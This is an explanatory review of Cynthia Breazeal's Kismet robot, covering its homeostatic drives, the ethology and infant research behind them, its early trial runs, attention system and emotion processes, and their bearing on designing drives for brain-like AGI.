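# Homeostatic drives and emotion systems in sociable robots: Kismet, its successors and their bearing on brain-like AGI

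## The ideas behind Kismet: drives, homeostasis and infants

Kismet was a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal and her colleagues built at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, starting in 1997. It had big blue eyes with cameras in them and movable eyebrows, ears and lips, and by 2000 it ran on fifteen networked computers. Breazeal, then a doctoral student of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, wanted a machine that could one day learn from people as a small child does, by playing with them face to face. *Sociable Machines*, her doctoral thesis (Breazeal, 2000), describes the machinery for such play and leaves the learning to future work. That machinery includes drives, which are internal quantities that drift away from their desired range unless a suitable stimulus or activity brings them back. Kismet had one drive for company, one for stimulation by toys and other objects, and one for rest.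 Breazeal admitted that giving a robot "drives" and "emotions" looked outlandish at the time, but she took these old ideas from physiology, psychology and the study of animal behaviour.

### Homeostasis

The oldest of these ideas is homeostasis, which means keeping an internal quantity, such as body temperature, within a bounded range. The physiologist Claude Bernard described how organisms hold their internal environment steady, and Walter Cannon later coined the word. According to *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution*, a homeostatic system needs a sensor that detects changes in the quantity, an effector that can alter it, and a negative feedback connection between the two.

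A household thermostat has all of these features. If it controls both a heater and an air conditioner, and is set to 20 °C with a tolerance of one degree either way, the heater comes on below 19 degrees and the air conditioner above 21. Between those temperatures, neither switches on. The set point is 20 °C, and the tolerance band prevents constant switching in response to tiny changes. The feedback is called "negative" because the response opposes the deviation, pushing the temperature back towards the set point. The house can be too cold or too hot, and these need opposite responses. Regulation has to continue indefinitely because the house keeps losing or gaining heat.

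Physiologists use the thermostat analogy constantly, but it may not fit every case. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that blood calcium and blood glucose have set points. The question is simpler for a robot, because the programmer writes in the set point. Engineers and physiologists had already shared the thermostat idea for decades. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, who worked closely with Cannon, published a paper with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow that linked self-regulation in animals to the feedback systems that engineers design (Billman, *Homeostasis*, 2020).

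### From need to drive

Homeostasis explains why a cold animal shivers, but not why a hungry one goes looking for food. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed drive reduction as an explanation in 1943, and *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* summarizes his idea. Going without food puts the animal into an unpleasant state, called a drive, which makes it active. Eating reduces the drive, and that reduction reinforces whatever the animal did to get the food, so the animal is more likely to do the same thing the next time it is hungry.

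Drive reduction was the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, according to Keramati and Gutkin in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. One fault they list is that the theory doesn't explain why money, or a light that predicts food, comes to motivate behaviour even though neither reduces any drive.

Experiments were an even bigger problem for Hull's theory. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, gives most weight to work from the 1960s in which researchers placed electrodes in the brains of rats, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus. The rats worked eagerly to switch the current on, but when the experimenters gave it for free, the same current made them start eating or drinking. This contradicts Hull's account, under which a current that raises hunger should be a punishment. Other studies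 separated the relief of hunger from the taste of food. In some of them, rats didn't bother to press a bar that pumped nutrients straight into their stomachs. They did learn to press it when the nutrients came with a taste of saccharin, though saccharin alone was not enough either. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein kept eating their normal meals and became obese.

Berridge concludes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive, and only secondarily by being unpleasant. The older view, that animals eat to relieve the unpleasantness, still has some support. Mice avoid a flavour they tasted while experimenters stimulated certain hunger neurons, which suggests that the hunger was unpleasant, but in other experiments mice worked to turn the same neurons on.

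This applies to Kismet less than one might expect, because Breazeal adopted only half of Hull's theory. Kismet's drives build up and suitable activities reduce them, but in the thesis this reduction reinforces nothing. Breazeal lists a reinforcement signal from the drives among the extensions she would like to add. The evidence from rats and dogs therefore doesn't count against Kismet's drives as a control system, though it does count against going further and treating the relief of a need as the whole of reward.

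### Hunger as the ethologists saw it

Breazeal drew more on Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, two founders of ethology (the study of animal behaviour in natural surroundings). They studied how an animal chooses what to do when it has several needs and can usually attend to only one at a time. In Breazeal's summary of their work, behaviours such as feeding, resting and defending a territory compete for control of the animal's body according to their relevance, which depends on its internal state and on what it perceives. Either factor can offset the other, so a starving fox might chase a faint rustle in the grass, while a well-fed one ignores a vole in plain view.

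Kismet's perceptual system borrows the idea of releasers from Lorenz and Tinbergen. A releaser is an innate filter that responds to the few features that reliably mark something of biological importance. Their standard example, from a 1938 article, is the greylag goose, which stretches out its neck to retrieve an egg. They treated this as instinctive behaviour that a specific stimulus sets off, as IntroPsych's *konrad lorenz* describes. Because a releaser responds to so few features, an experimenter can fool the animal with a dummy that has them. Releasers suited Kismet because its vision was crude. It counted anything that moved and had a face as a person, and anything colourful that moved as a toy. Breazeal also widened the term so that a releaser could depend on the robot's internal state as well as on what its cameras detected.

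Lorenz and Tinbergen also divided the pursuit of a need into phases. The fox's searching and stalking are appetitive behaviours, which bring it to a place where it can satisfy the need. Eating is the consummatory behaviour, which satisfies the need directly. It comes last because it removes the hunger that motivated the fox to look for food. Tinbergen arranged these behaviours in a hierarchy. Motivation enters at the top, at a centre for feeding or for reproduction, and flows down towards increasingly specific acts, but a block at each level holds it back until the animal meets the right stimulus. His worked example was the breeding behaviour of the male stickleback, a small fish. Breazeal kept this layout for Kismet, with the drives acting at the top.

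*Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a 2025 review, still uses the division into phases. It describes the appetitive phase as the flexible one, which relies on food cues and trial and error. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* reports that different conditions start the two phases and that the phases depend on separate neural structures.

The scheme fits the need for company less well than it fits hunger. In the 1950s Robert Hinde and other ethologists objected that many sequences of behaviour end when the animal reaches a certain situation, with no final act comparable to eating. Seeking company seems to be one of these, since it is hard to say which act would correspond to eating.

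### Infants and caregivers

In these theories, hunger is mostly a problem of too little food. It grows, and eating reduces it. Breazeal turned to research on infants to work out what too much company would look like and what a helpless creature could do about it.

A baby can do very little about its surroundings directly. It can shut its eyes, look away or cry, and it depends on a caregiver to do the rest. When the baby looks content, she tends to keep the play at its current level. When it seems to lose interest, she livens things up, and when there is too much commotion, the baby looks anxious or cries until she calms things down. Breazeal's early Kismet paper, *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, treats this as two-way regulation, in which the infant's expressions adjust the mother's behaviour and her behaviour adjusts the infant's state.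 In the thermostat analogy, the baby's face is the temperature reading and the caregiver is both the heater and the air conditioner. This feedback loop works only if she can read the baby's face and cares to respond.

Breazeal wanted this loop to support learning. She cites the psychologist Kenneth Kaye, who compared the caregiver to an animal trainer. A trainer keeps an animal moderately hungry because it performs and learns best in that state, and a caregiver keeps a baby moderately aroused for the same reason.

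Within that range the adult can teach. Psychologists call this support scaffolding, and Breazeal takes the idea from a 1976 paper by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross. The adult removes distractions, draws attention to the features that matter, and lets the child experience the result of a task before it can do the task alone. For example, parents hold a baby upright so that it makes stepping movements before it can walk. Some scaffolding is unintentional. Babies suck in bursts and mothers tend to jiggle them in the pauses, which Kaye saw as the earliest form of taking turns. Edward Tronick and his colleagues divided the exchanges seen by three months into initiation, mutual orientation, greeting, play dialogue and disengagement, and Breazeal used these phases as a guide for Kismet's exchanges.

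What the baby learns from all this is, to begin with, what its own signals do. In the early months, on Kaye's account, the mother supplies all the meaning. She treats a coo or a kick as a remark and answers it. Because she answers consistently, the baby can discover which of its acts bring which responses, and over time it comes to use different cries for different purposes. Breazeal stresses that the infant's drives give it a reason to learn this at all: it is strongly biased towards signals that get its needs met. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, sort the innate responses that start the process into four groups:

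- affective responses, which lead the adult to credit the baby with feelings
- exploratory responses, from which the adult infers curiosity and desires
- protective responses, which keep the baby away from harm and bring out concern
- regulatory responses, which keep stimulation from becoming too strong or too weak

They set out to build all four into Kismet.

This picture rests largely on studies from the 1970s, and Breazeal used it to design Kismet without testing it on infants. Some parts, such as the pauses and the jiggling, mostly just describe what adults and infants do. Her claim that adults *must* treat infants as intentional beings for the infants to develop properly is much stronger. Observing ordinary mothers and babies can't establish it, because such studies include no infants who are treated otherwise. Kismet's design depends only on the weaker claim that adults readily treat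 infants this way.

### Machines with needs before Kismet

Real and imaginary robots had hunger long before Kismet. In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, Arkin traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who described a "schematic sowbug" in 1939 as a thought experiment. The hungrier the creature, the more readily it turned and moved towards a stimulus such as food. Grey Walter's robot turtle of the late 1940s had a simpler version, in effect a rule to avoid light unless it needed to recharge.

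The idea became more useful in the 1980s with behaviour-based robots, of which Brooks's insect-like machines were the best known. Such a robot has no central planner. Many simple routines connect its sensors to its motors in parallel, and its behaviour results from their interaction. The robot reacts quickly, but whatever is in front of it can end up dictating what it does. Adding internal variables is one remedy. Arkin (1989), in *Dynamic replanning for a mobile robot based on internal sensing*, used the term "homeostatic control" for a simulated robot that changed its planned path in response to its internal sensors, an approach modelled on the mammalian hormone system.

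Around the time of Kismet, Arkin and his colleagues also built a six-legged robot modelled on the praying mantis, with variables for hunger, fear and sex drive. Hunger rose steadily, twice as fast as the sex drive, and dropped to zero when the robot reached a "prey" object. Fear jumped to a fixed high value whenever a "predator" was in view. The robot headed for prey when its hunger was high and ignored it when its hunger was low, which clearly demonstrates that internal state can reorder behaviour. However, hunger could not fall below zero, so the robot could not overeat. Kismet's drives instead had a target range, which too much company could push them out of.

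Breazeal drew most closely on earlier software. Pattie Maes had built networks of simple units that excite or inhibit one another by passing activation. Bruce Blumberg had used ideas from ethology to organise the behaviour of an animated dog that people could play with by gesture. His system also used drives as a reinforcement signal for learning. Kismet's architecture follows the work of both Maes and Blumberg, and its emotion processes most closely resemble those of Juan Velásquez's Cathexis model.

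An incident with Cog, the humanoid torso that Brooks's group was developing, prompted the building of a new robot. One day the group ran Cog's arm and its vision system at the same time, unconnected. Breazeal wiggled an eraser on the table. Cog's head and eyes turned to it, the arm reached and missed, and she wiggled it again. To an onlooker they were playing a game, but Breazeal was supplying the turn-taking herself without noticing. Brooks, who saw a tape of it, told Discover in *The Robot That Loves People* that he knew nobody had programmed Cog to take turns.

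She concluded that playful interaction was easier to achieve than she had thought, but that Cog was the wrong robot for it. It was the size of a linebacker, and its face was expressionless and too high up for people to treat it as a baby. So in the summer of 1997 she took a spare Cog head, lengthened the neck and added a jaw. The eyes came from a special-effects supplier, who advised her to make them big and blue. The drives were meant to give a caregiver something to do, and MIT News' *Team builds 'sociable' robot* reports that the team modelled the face on features known to draw caregiving from adults.

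### The question for brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and carry out most of the mental work people do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind whose learning and motivation would use algorithms similar to the brain's. In researcher Steven Byrnes's terms, it would combine a Learning Subsystem that starts from scratch with a Steering Subsystem that holds innate drives. Its designers would have to choose those drives, and one proposal is to copy human social instincts, the innate reactions that contribute to our social behaviour and moral intuitions. Breazeal had already programmed a need for company into Kismet and had people interact with it. Do its designed social drives resemble human social instincts closely enough to guide the design of a brain-like AGI?

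## Kismet's drives and the first trials, 1997 to 2000

Kismet's designers represented its need for company as a single number between −2000 and 2000, which they wanted to stay near zero. The number rose while nobody was in front of the robot and fell while its cameras detected a face. *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, by Breazeal and Scassellati, gives the fullest account of the early system. At that stage the drives could change Kismet's facial expression but could not yet direct its eyes, so the robot could not look for company.

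### One kind of process, three regimes

The designers built the whole motivation system out of one small kind of process, similar to an artificial neuron. It takes in numbers from other processes, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant called the bias:

A = (w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ) + b

Here A is the activation level, each i is an input with weight w, and b is the bias. Positive weights excite the process and negative weights inhibit it. If A rises above a threshold, the process becomes active and can pass some of its activation to other processes or help to move the face. Each drive, emotion process, behaviour and percept (the signal that a face or some other object is in view) works this way.

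The system does not adjust its weights through experience. In her thesis, Breazeal describes the many settings that a designer has to tune by hand as a drawback that comes with such rich behaviour.

One input to each drive is a timer that keeps raising the drive's level, which can also fall below zero. A high positive level means too little stimulation, and a large negative level means too much. The drive is in balance in the range between them, called the homeostatic regime. Because the timer only raises the level, Kismet always drifted towards too little stimulation when left alone.

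Kismet's designers chose the balanced range of its drives to mark good conditions for learning, with enough going on to be interesting but no more than the vision software could follow. In an animal, the acceptable range of body temperature or blood sugar follows from what keeps it alive, whereas a lack of company could not damage Kismet.

The system had three drives:

- The social drive ran from "lonely" at the positive end to "asocial" at the negative end. A person who moved too much, or came too close to the cameras, pushed it towards asocial.
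- The stimulation drive ran from "bored" to "confused" and responded to toys and other moving objects.
- The fatigue drive rose for as long as Kismet was awake. Its purpose was to let the robot shut the world out for a while.

Breazeal's earliest paper on the system, from 1998, also describes a "security" drive, which was later dropped. It was to depend on predictions that the robot would learn to make about the effects of its own actions. As long as those predictions came true, the drive would climb towards "secure", which counted as too little challenge. A failed prediction would push it back towards "insecure". The aim was to keep Kismet in surroundings that it could mostly predict but still learn from.

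This drive could not operate until Kismet could make predictions, and the system that Breazeal tested in 1998 left out everything specific to learning. The later accounts list only three drives. A similar "mastery/curiosity" drive appears in the thesis as a possible extension. It would make the robot prefer novelty when its surroundings became too predictable.

### Why a drive needs a person or a toy

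A drive cannot bring itself down. It falls only while its consummatory behaviour is active, and each drive has one: *socialize* for the social drive, *play* for stimulation and *sleep* for fatigue. Sleep has the simplest loop:

1. The fatigue drive rises with time and excites the sleep behaviour more and more.
2. The activation of the sleep behaviour passes its threshold, and Kismet closes its eyes.
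3. The sleep behaviour inhibits the drive, so the drive falls.
4. The falling drive excites the sleep behaviour less, until the behaviour drops below its threshold and Kismet wakes up.

However strong the social drive, the socialize behavior stayed off until the cameras detected a face of sufficient intensity, and play likewise required a moving object. Breazeal and Scassellati give the minimum intensity as 400 on a scale from 0 to 2000. The software rated intensity by motion. The small head movements that people make in conversation were enough, but a person who sat perfectly still presumably might not have reached the minimum.

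The designers did this on purpose because they wanted the robot to depend on people who could one day teach it. They allowed that Kismet might eventually meet its need for stimulation by playing with its own voice, but they planned no similar exception for its need for company.

The dependence on outside input also explains how Kismet could be overstimulated. A face that moves vigorously enough keeps the socialize behaviour active even after the social drive has dropped to zero and stopped exciting it. The behaviour then keeps pushing the drive down, out of the homeostatic regime and into the overwhelmed one. The stimulation has to stop before the timer can raise the drive again.

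In this example, the drive's range, the minimum of 400 for a face, and the homeostatic regime's upper limit of 400 (reported for the stimulation drive) come from Breazeal and Scassellati. The other numbers are illustrative. The timer adds 400 to the social drive at every step. When socialize is active, its activation is the intensity of the face plus half the drive, as long as the drive is positive, and it reduces the drive by half of that activation. The homeostatic regime's lower limit is −400.

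| Step | Face intensity | Socialize activation | Change in drive | Drive afterwards | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 400 | edge of balance |
| 1 | none | off | +400 | 800 | under-stimulated |
| 2 | 200 (too weak) | off | +400 | 1200 | under-stimulated |
| 3 | 800 | 1400 | −300 | 900 | under-stimulated |
| 4 | 800 | 1250 | −225 | 675 | under-stimulated |
| 5 | 800 | 1138 | −169 | 506 | under-stimulated |
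| 6 | 800 | 1053 | −127 | 380 | homeostatic |
| 7 | 1700 | 1890 | −545 | −165 | homeostatic |
| 8 | 1700 | 1700 | −450 | −615 | overwhelmed |
| 9 | 1700 | 1700 | −450 | −1065 | overwhelmed |
| 10 | none | off | +400 | −665 | overwhelmed |
| 11 | none | off | +400 | −265 | homeostatic |

In step 3, for example, the activation is 800 plus half of 1200, or 1400. Half of that is 700, so the drive loses 700 and gains 400 from the timer. If the person had continued at 800 after step 6, the drive would have kept losing a quarter of its value at each step and settled close to zero, where the timer and the behaviour cancel out. At 600, it would have settled at 400, on the edge of loneliness. The intensity of the company therefore determines both whether the drive falls and where it settles. Kismet's real settings were less strict than these and tolerated stimuli anywhere between 400 and 1600.

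### Sleep as a reset

Sleep relieved Kismet's fatigue and returned all its drives to their homeostatic regimes, which Breazeal called a "motivation reboot". She included this because Kismet relied on a caregiver who might not notice its distress or might ignore it, which could leave a drive at its limit indefinitely. So when any drive reached an extreme, the robot went to sleep and woke up with its drives in balance. Breazeal compares this with infants, who may fall into a disturbed sleep when extremely distressed.

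In the original plan, Kismet would also use sleep to sort out what it had learned during the day and fit it into the rest of its control system. Because there was no learning, sleep served only as a reset.

The reset is the least lifelike part of the design, since a hungry animal that takes a nap wakes up hungry. By the rule as Breazeal states it, a Kismet that nobody visited would eventually have fallen asleep and woken with its social drive satisfied. That is convenient in a laboratory robot, but it means company was only one of two ways to satisfy the drive.

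### What counted as a face

The social drive could respond only to what the vision software classed as a face. The software used a ratio template, a method devised by the vision researcher Pawan Sinha. It works because some parts of a face are nearly always darker than others, whatever the lighting. For instance, the eyes are usually darker than the skin around them, and the nose is brighter than its surroundings.

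The template covers a patch of the image 14 pixels wide and 16 high, and divides it into 16 regions. The software calculates the average brightness of each region and then checks 23 relations between pairs of regions. A relation holds if the first region is more than 1.1 times as bright as the second. Eleven relations are "essential" and twelve are "confirming". The software reports a face if at least ten of the essential relations and eight of the confirming ones hold. It can move on to the next patch as soon as two essential relations have failed, which makes the search about four times faster. It also saves time by searching mainly where something has just moved or where it has recently found a face.

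The template was quick but not very accurate. In a standard set of 48 still photographs, showing 16 people under three kinds of lighting, it found 34 faces, or 71%. Three people, one with a full beard and another with very dark-rimmed glasses, accounted for nine of the 14 misses. Other methods of the time did considerably better on still images.

Breazeal and Scassellati reply that the photographs are the wrong test. A caregiver faces the robot, stays close and moves to catch its attention, and missing a face in one video frame matters little if the detector finds it in the next. In an earlier live test of the same detector, the system turned to a face and captured a close-up of an eye in 94% of trials. Their reply is convincing for missed faces, because a cooperative person soon corrects those, but it doesn't address things that resemble a face, which the template accepts just as readily.

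### Sliders, a hand, a slinky and a toy cow

In the first trials, Kismet's drives received no camera input. Instead, a person "played" with the robot by moving sliders on a computer screen, which supplied the numbers that the cameras would later provide. Kismet had eyebrows and ears but no eyelids or mouth yet. Breazeal reports that its expressions effectively regulated the interaction. But setting a stimulus with a slider is very different from playing with a baby, so the trials mostly tested whether the drives, emotion processes and facial expressions worked together as intended.

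For the next set of runs, Breazeal and Scassellati connected the cameras. The software sorted everything it detected into faces, which fed the social drive, and other moving things, which fed the stimulation drive. An experimenter waved a hand, moved an orange plastic slinky, showed her own face, or held up a black-and-white plush cow, while the computer recorded the activation levels. In each case she first withheld the stimulus, then presented it gently, then excessively, and then let the robot recover.

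The run with the waving hand started with the stimulation drive above 400, in the bored range, and a sad expression on Kismet's face. From 5 to 25 seconds, the experimenter made small, gentle waves, with an average intensity between 400 and 1600. The drive came down into the homeostatic regime, and the expression changed to interest, which lasted until she switched to large, sweeping movements above 1600 at 45 seconds. The drive then moved toward the overwhelmed end of its range, and a fearful expression grew, peaking at 1500 out of a possible 2000 at about 75 seconds. She stopped until the expression eased, then resumed gently, and the look of interest returned. At 105 seconds she stopped for good, and the sad expression came back. The thesis describes a run with the same timings and peak of fear, but with a person waving a toy instead of a hand.

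The slinky produced much the same pattern, with a longer period of overstimulation. Two movements, at 30 and 35 seconds, were too strong but had no lasting effect because the drive responds to stimulation over time. Between 75 and 105 seconds, the experimenter swept the slinky about vigorously. When the drive passed −1600, anger began to mix with the fear.

A face affected the social drive instead and led to different expressions. The experimenter faced Kismet at 10 seconds, moving only slightly, as people do in conversation, and its expression changed from sadness to interest and happiness. From 60 to 90 seconds, she swayed back and forth in front of it. The social drive fell towards −1800, and Kismet looked disgusted and then angry as well. She turned her face away until the drive recovered, and when she turned back at 115 seconds, Kismet looked happy. At 135 seconds she turned away again,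 long enough to make the robot "lonely", and it looked sad until she returned at 170 seconds.

Kismet's designers had it show disgust at too much company and fear at too many moving objects. The two expressions differed only so that the caregiver could tell which was the problem.

The plush cow had the same effect as the human face. Its face satisfied the ratio template, so Kismet "cheered up" when the cow appeared at 5 seconds, and showed disgust and anger when the experimenter swung it about between 50 and 78 seconds. After a break she showed Kismet the cow's face again, and it became happy again. At 118 seconds she turned the cow around, and with only its backside in view, the social drive climbed back to lonely. She turned the cow to face the robot at 145 seconds, and Kismet looked happy and interested at the end of the run.

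Ethologists produce the same kind of mistake in animals by using dummies. The mistake also shows that Kismet's social drive regulated the amount of moderately moving, face-like pattern in front of its cameras. People were the main source of that pattern under normal conditions, so someone watching Kismet brighten at a friendly face would naturally mistake this regulation for a need for people.

The last two runs tested what happened when the person did not back off. In one, the experimenter kept moving the stuffed animal despite the disgust and anger on Kismet's face. The social drive hit its limit at 30 seconds. Kismet went into emergency sleep and woke up with its drives in balance, looking interested.

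The other run concerned fatigue. Kismet looked more and more tired until, at 95 seconds, the fatigue drive passed 1600. Because nobody was interacting with it, the robot fell asleep. It later woke up, and the next time it grew tired, the person kept playing with it. Play inhibits sleep, so Kismet stayed awake, and at around 215 seconds its tiredness began to turn to anger. The anger reached 1800, which Breazeal and Scassellati liken to a tantrum. Eventually the fatigue drive came close to its maximum and forced the robot to sleep anyway.

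These runs show that the circuit behaved as its designers intended. Kismet could look happy or disgusted at the same face depending on how vigorously the face moved, and could react to the same game with interest or fury depending on how tired the robot was. Breazeal and Scassellati also conclude, more broadly, that the robot's expressions regulate what the person does, in an ongoing "dance" between the two. The runs give much weaker support for this. The experimenter decided when to be gentle and when to overdo it, and she already knew what each expression meant. She did stop waving when Kismet looked terrified, but her reaction cannot show whether the expressions would make sense to people without that knowledge.

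### Looking for company

By the time of the thesis in 2000, Kismet could look around for what it lacked. In this version, Breazeal had the three drives compete, and the robot served only one at a time. Which drive won depended on how far each was out of balance and on what was available, so a toy in plain view could tip the choice towards play. The winning drive passed activation down to more specific behaviours, which for the social drive were seeking people, engaging with them and avoiding them.

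Each behaviour had a frustration level that rose steadily until the behaviour reached its goal. Rising frustration weakened the behaviour, so an unsuccessful search eventually gave way to a competing behaviour.

These behaviours influenced where Kismet looked. The vision software made separate maps of the scene for bright colours, motion and skin tone, with higher scores for more striking spots. It multiplied each map by a factor called a gain, added the maps together, and directed the eyes to the highest-scoring region. Seeking people raised the gain on skin tone, and avoiding them lowered it. Seeking and avoiding toys did the same to the gain on colour. The gains always added up to the same total, so raising one meant lowering others. A person could still draw the robot's gaze to an object it was not seeking by shaking it, because motion added to the object's score.

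A fourth map stopped Kismet from staring. It applied to the centre of the robot's view, with a weight that changed over time:

w = W × max(−1, 1 − t/T)

Here t is the time since the neck last moved, W was 10 and T was 5 seconds. The weight started at +10, which helped the robot keep looking at a new target. It fell to zero after five seconds and to −10 after ten, by which time almost anything off to the side was more attractive. When the neck moved, the weight returned to +10, and the robot could soon look back at the previous target.

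Breazeal first tested the effect of the gains with a face in the background and a brightly coloured block that took up much more of the view. With a high gain on skin tone, Kismet spent 86% of the time looking at the face and 14% looking at the block. With a high gain on colour, the figures were 28% and 72%. She then let Kismet's behaviours set the gains. Kismet looked at the face 80% of the time when seeking people and only 5% when avoiding them. It looked at the toy 83% of the time when seeking toys and 24% when avoiding them. When seeking people, it typically watched the face, glanced at the toy when the face's novelty wore off, and quickly looked back at the face.

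Breazeal designed the gains to have this effect, so the result isn't surprising, but the earlier runs could not have shown it. In these trials, the robot's need for company changed which parts of the scene it responded to, as hunger makes an animal notice food. This happened before any decision about what to do with the person it found.

However, the new system identified people even more crudely than the old one at this first stage, by looking for the colour of skin. A pixel qualified if its red value was at least 1.1 times its green value and at least 0.9 times its blue value, but no more than twice the larger of the two. It also had to be neither very dark nor saturated. This test accepted 4.7% of all possible colours, including those of some wooden doors, some cream walls and a bright pink cup. Kismet used a version of the face template only afterwards, to find the eyes in a region it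 had already selected.

In the early runs, Kismet's only defences against too much stimulation were its expression and the emergency sleep. In later runs it could look and turn, which let it end the stimulation by itself. In one 50-second run, Kismet began with a sad expression, searching for a toy. A caregiver presented one at about 13 seconds, and by 20 seconds the stimulation drive was back in balance. Kismet followed the toy with its eyes and neck until about 35 seconds, when the movement became excessive and the robot's expression changed from displeasure to fear. At 38 seconds it swung its head away, which put the toy out of view.

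A run of about 130 seconds with a caregiver looked more like a social exchange. Kismet searched for a face, made eye contact at about 10 seconds, wiggled its ears in greeting and began to take turns babbling with her. When she left its view at 28 seconds, it looked sad and searched until she came back at 42 seconds. Later it turned to a toy for a while, returned to her, and then went back to the toy. These steps correspond to the five phases that Tronick and his colleagues found in interactions between mothers and babies. Breazeal points out that nobody programmed the phases themselves, which arose from the interaction between the drives, the behaviours and the person. That is true of the overall sequence, but she did program many of its steps, such as a greeting behaviour that became active when somebody came within range.

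Breazeal designed the system to keep up a social exchange for about twenty minutes. After that, the other drives usually took over, and Kismet became fussy and easily distracted. People tended to notice the change and offer it a toy.

### Learning to manipulate the caregiver

Breazeal also meant the drives to play a part in Kismet's learning, but none of these trials tested this. The first thing she wanted Kismet to learn from people was how to get its needs met. In the 1998 paper, she says the robot is to learn how to "manipulate the caretaker" into satisfying its drives. The same phrase appears in the paper with Scassellati, and the thesis still describes each social exchange as an attempt by the robot to manipulate the caregiver.

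The plan was for Kismet to learn to use its signals as babies learn to use their cries. In her thesis, Breazeal gives an example in which the robot happens to make a certain sound and the caregiver responds by showing it a toy. This lowers the stimulation drive, which acts as a reward, so Kismet is more likely to make the sound again the next time it is bored. If the caregiver keeps responding in the same way, the sound becomes a request for that toy, which Breazeal calls "a simple act of meaning".

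In the work described in the thesis, Kismet never learned from its meetings with people, so more meetings would not have made it better at getting company.

Breazeal chose psychological theories partly because they were easy to apply and fitted together, even where newer ones existed. She says her tests measured how well the robot performed, not whether the theories were correct. So the success of the social drive in these runs is not evidence that human sociability works like a thermostat.

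The plan to add learning would have made Kismet's confusion of the toy cow with a person more serious. The confusion was harmless in the trials because Kismet had no way to get a cow. A robot that learned from drops in its social drive would have had as much reason to ask for the cow as for a person. The drive also did not depend on how the caregiver felt. It responded to whether a face was present and how much it moved, so a bored or unhappy caregiver who nodded at the right speed would have satisfied it completely.

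## Kismet's emotion system and expressive face, 1999 to 2003

If someone shook a toy close to Kismet's face, the robot looked frightened, and if the shaking went on, it closed its eyes and turned its head away. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) gives the fullest account of the stages of computation between the camera image and the frightened look. These stages also let very different things, such as a scolding voice or a long wait for company, affect the robot's expression. The emotion processes at the centre of the system are computations that compete to set Kismet's expression and behaviour. The name does not imply that the robot feels anything, and Breazeal writes in her thesis that Kismet is not conscious, "so it does not have feelings".

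### From a shaken toy to an escape

The vision software measures the toy's colour, size, motion and distance. Releasers combine these measurements with Kismet's current internal state to classify the toy. If the robot is serving its stimulation drive and the toy is neither too close nor too fast, the "desired toy" releaser activates. If the robot is serving its social drive instead, the same toy activates "undesired toy". A toy that is both too close and too fast activates "threatening toy".

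Context matters even more when no face is in view. If Kismet is seeking people, a releaser for a missing face prompts it to search, and after a long wait another releaser signals deprivation. If it is fleeing from a face, it has escaped, which counts as a success. Kismet also uses context to interpret speech. The software that classifies people's tone of voice tends to confuse soothing speech with neutral speech, so the releaser for soothing speech works only when Kismet is already distressed.

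Each active releaser then receives an affective tag, [A, V, S], of three numbers between −1250 and 1250. A is arousal, V is valence (how good or bad the thing is), and S is stance, which is positive for approach and negative for withdrawal. The threatening toy gets A = 1200, V = −1000 and S = −1000, so it is very arousing and very unpleasant, and it pushes Kismet strongly toward withdrawal.

Breazeal tagged intense stimuli with high arousal and weak or absent ones with low arousal. Stimuli that serve the robot's current goal get positive valence and an approaching stance. Whatever the goal, praise is pleasant and slightly arousing, while scolding is unpleasant and lowers arousal. Success at a task is pleasant. Delay is unpleasant, and its stance gradually shifts from withdrawal towards approach, so a robot that keeps failing to reach its goal moves from frustration to anger.

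Because every input is now expressed as the same three numbers, the system can combine the effects of a toy, a tone of voice and a neglected drive. In the next stage, each emotion process has its own elicitor. Each emotion occupies a region of the space defined by A, V and S. Fear's region, for example, has high arousal, negative valence and a withdrawing stance. The elicitor selects the values that suit its emotion from all the current tags and averages them. It then calculates how deep inside the region the average lies, correcting for the region's size so that emotions with large regions have no advantage. If any of the three dimensions has no suitable value, the elicitor outputs zero.

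Under this last rule, the shaken toy activates only the fear process, because its tag matches fear in arousal, valence and stance. The tag also matches sorrow in valence and stance, but sorrow needs low arousal. It matches anger in arousal and valence, but anger needs an approaching stance.

The activation of each emotion process is

A = E + B + P − δt

where A is now the activation level of the process (not the arousal value), and E is the output of its elicitor. B is a constant bias, which makes some emotions easier to set off than others. P is a persistence term that applies only while the emotion is active, and it stops the robot from flickering between two emotions of similar strength. The decay term, δt, brings an active emotion back down to its bias value.

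Suppose, using invented numbers, that fear is active with E = 900, B = 100 and P = 200, for a total of 1200, and that anger totals 1100. Without the persistence term P, fear would total only 1000 and anger would take over at once. With it, fear keeps control at first, but if fear decays by 100 a second, anger overtakes it after just over one second.

Only the process with the highest activation sends its [A, V, S] values to the motors that control Kismet's face, posture and voice, and it also activates one behaviour. Fear activates the flee behaviour, which starts with a display of fear. If the display doesn't stop the person, the robot closes its eyes, lowers its ears and turns away. Breazeal borrows the term "behavioural homeostasis" from the psychologist Robert Plutchik for this loop, in which an emotional response continues until it has corrected the relation between the creature and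 its surroundings.

### Why the face moves first

Each emotion process can change Kismet's expression once it passes a lower threshold and take over the robot's behaviour once it passes a higher one, so a person who shakes a toy too hard sees a frightened face before the robot turns away. In the run with the waving toy, the experimenter stopped when Kismet looked frightened, before it tried to escape.

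The gap between the thresholds gives the caregiver a chance to slow down before escape interrupts play. If she doesn't, she has at least seen why the robot turned away. Breazeal took part of this approach from film animators, who show a character's reaction before the action that follows from it. She followed two more of their rules by having Kismet express only one emotion at a time and hold each expression for several seconds, so people had time to read it.

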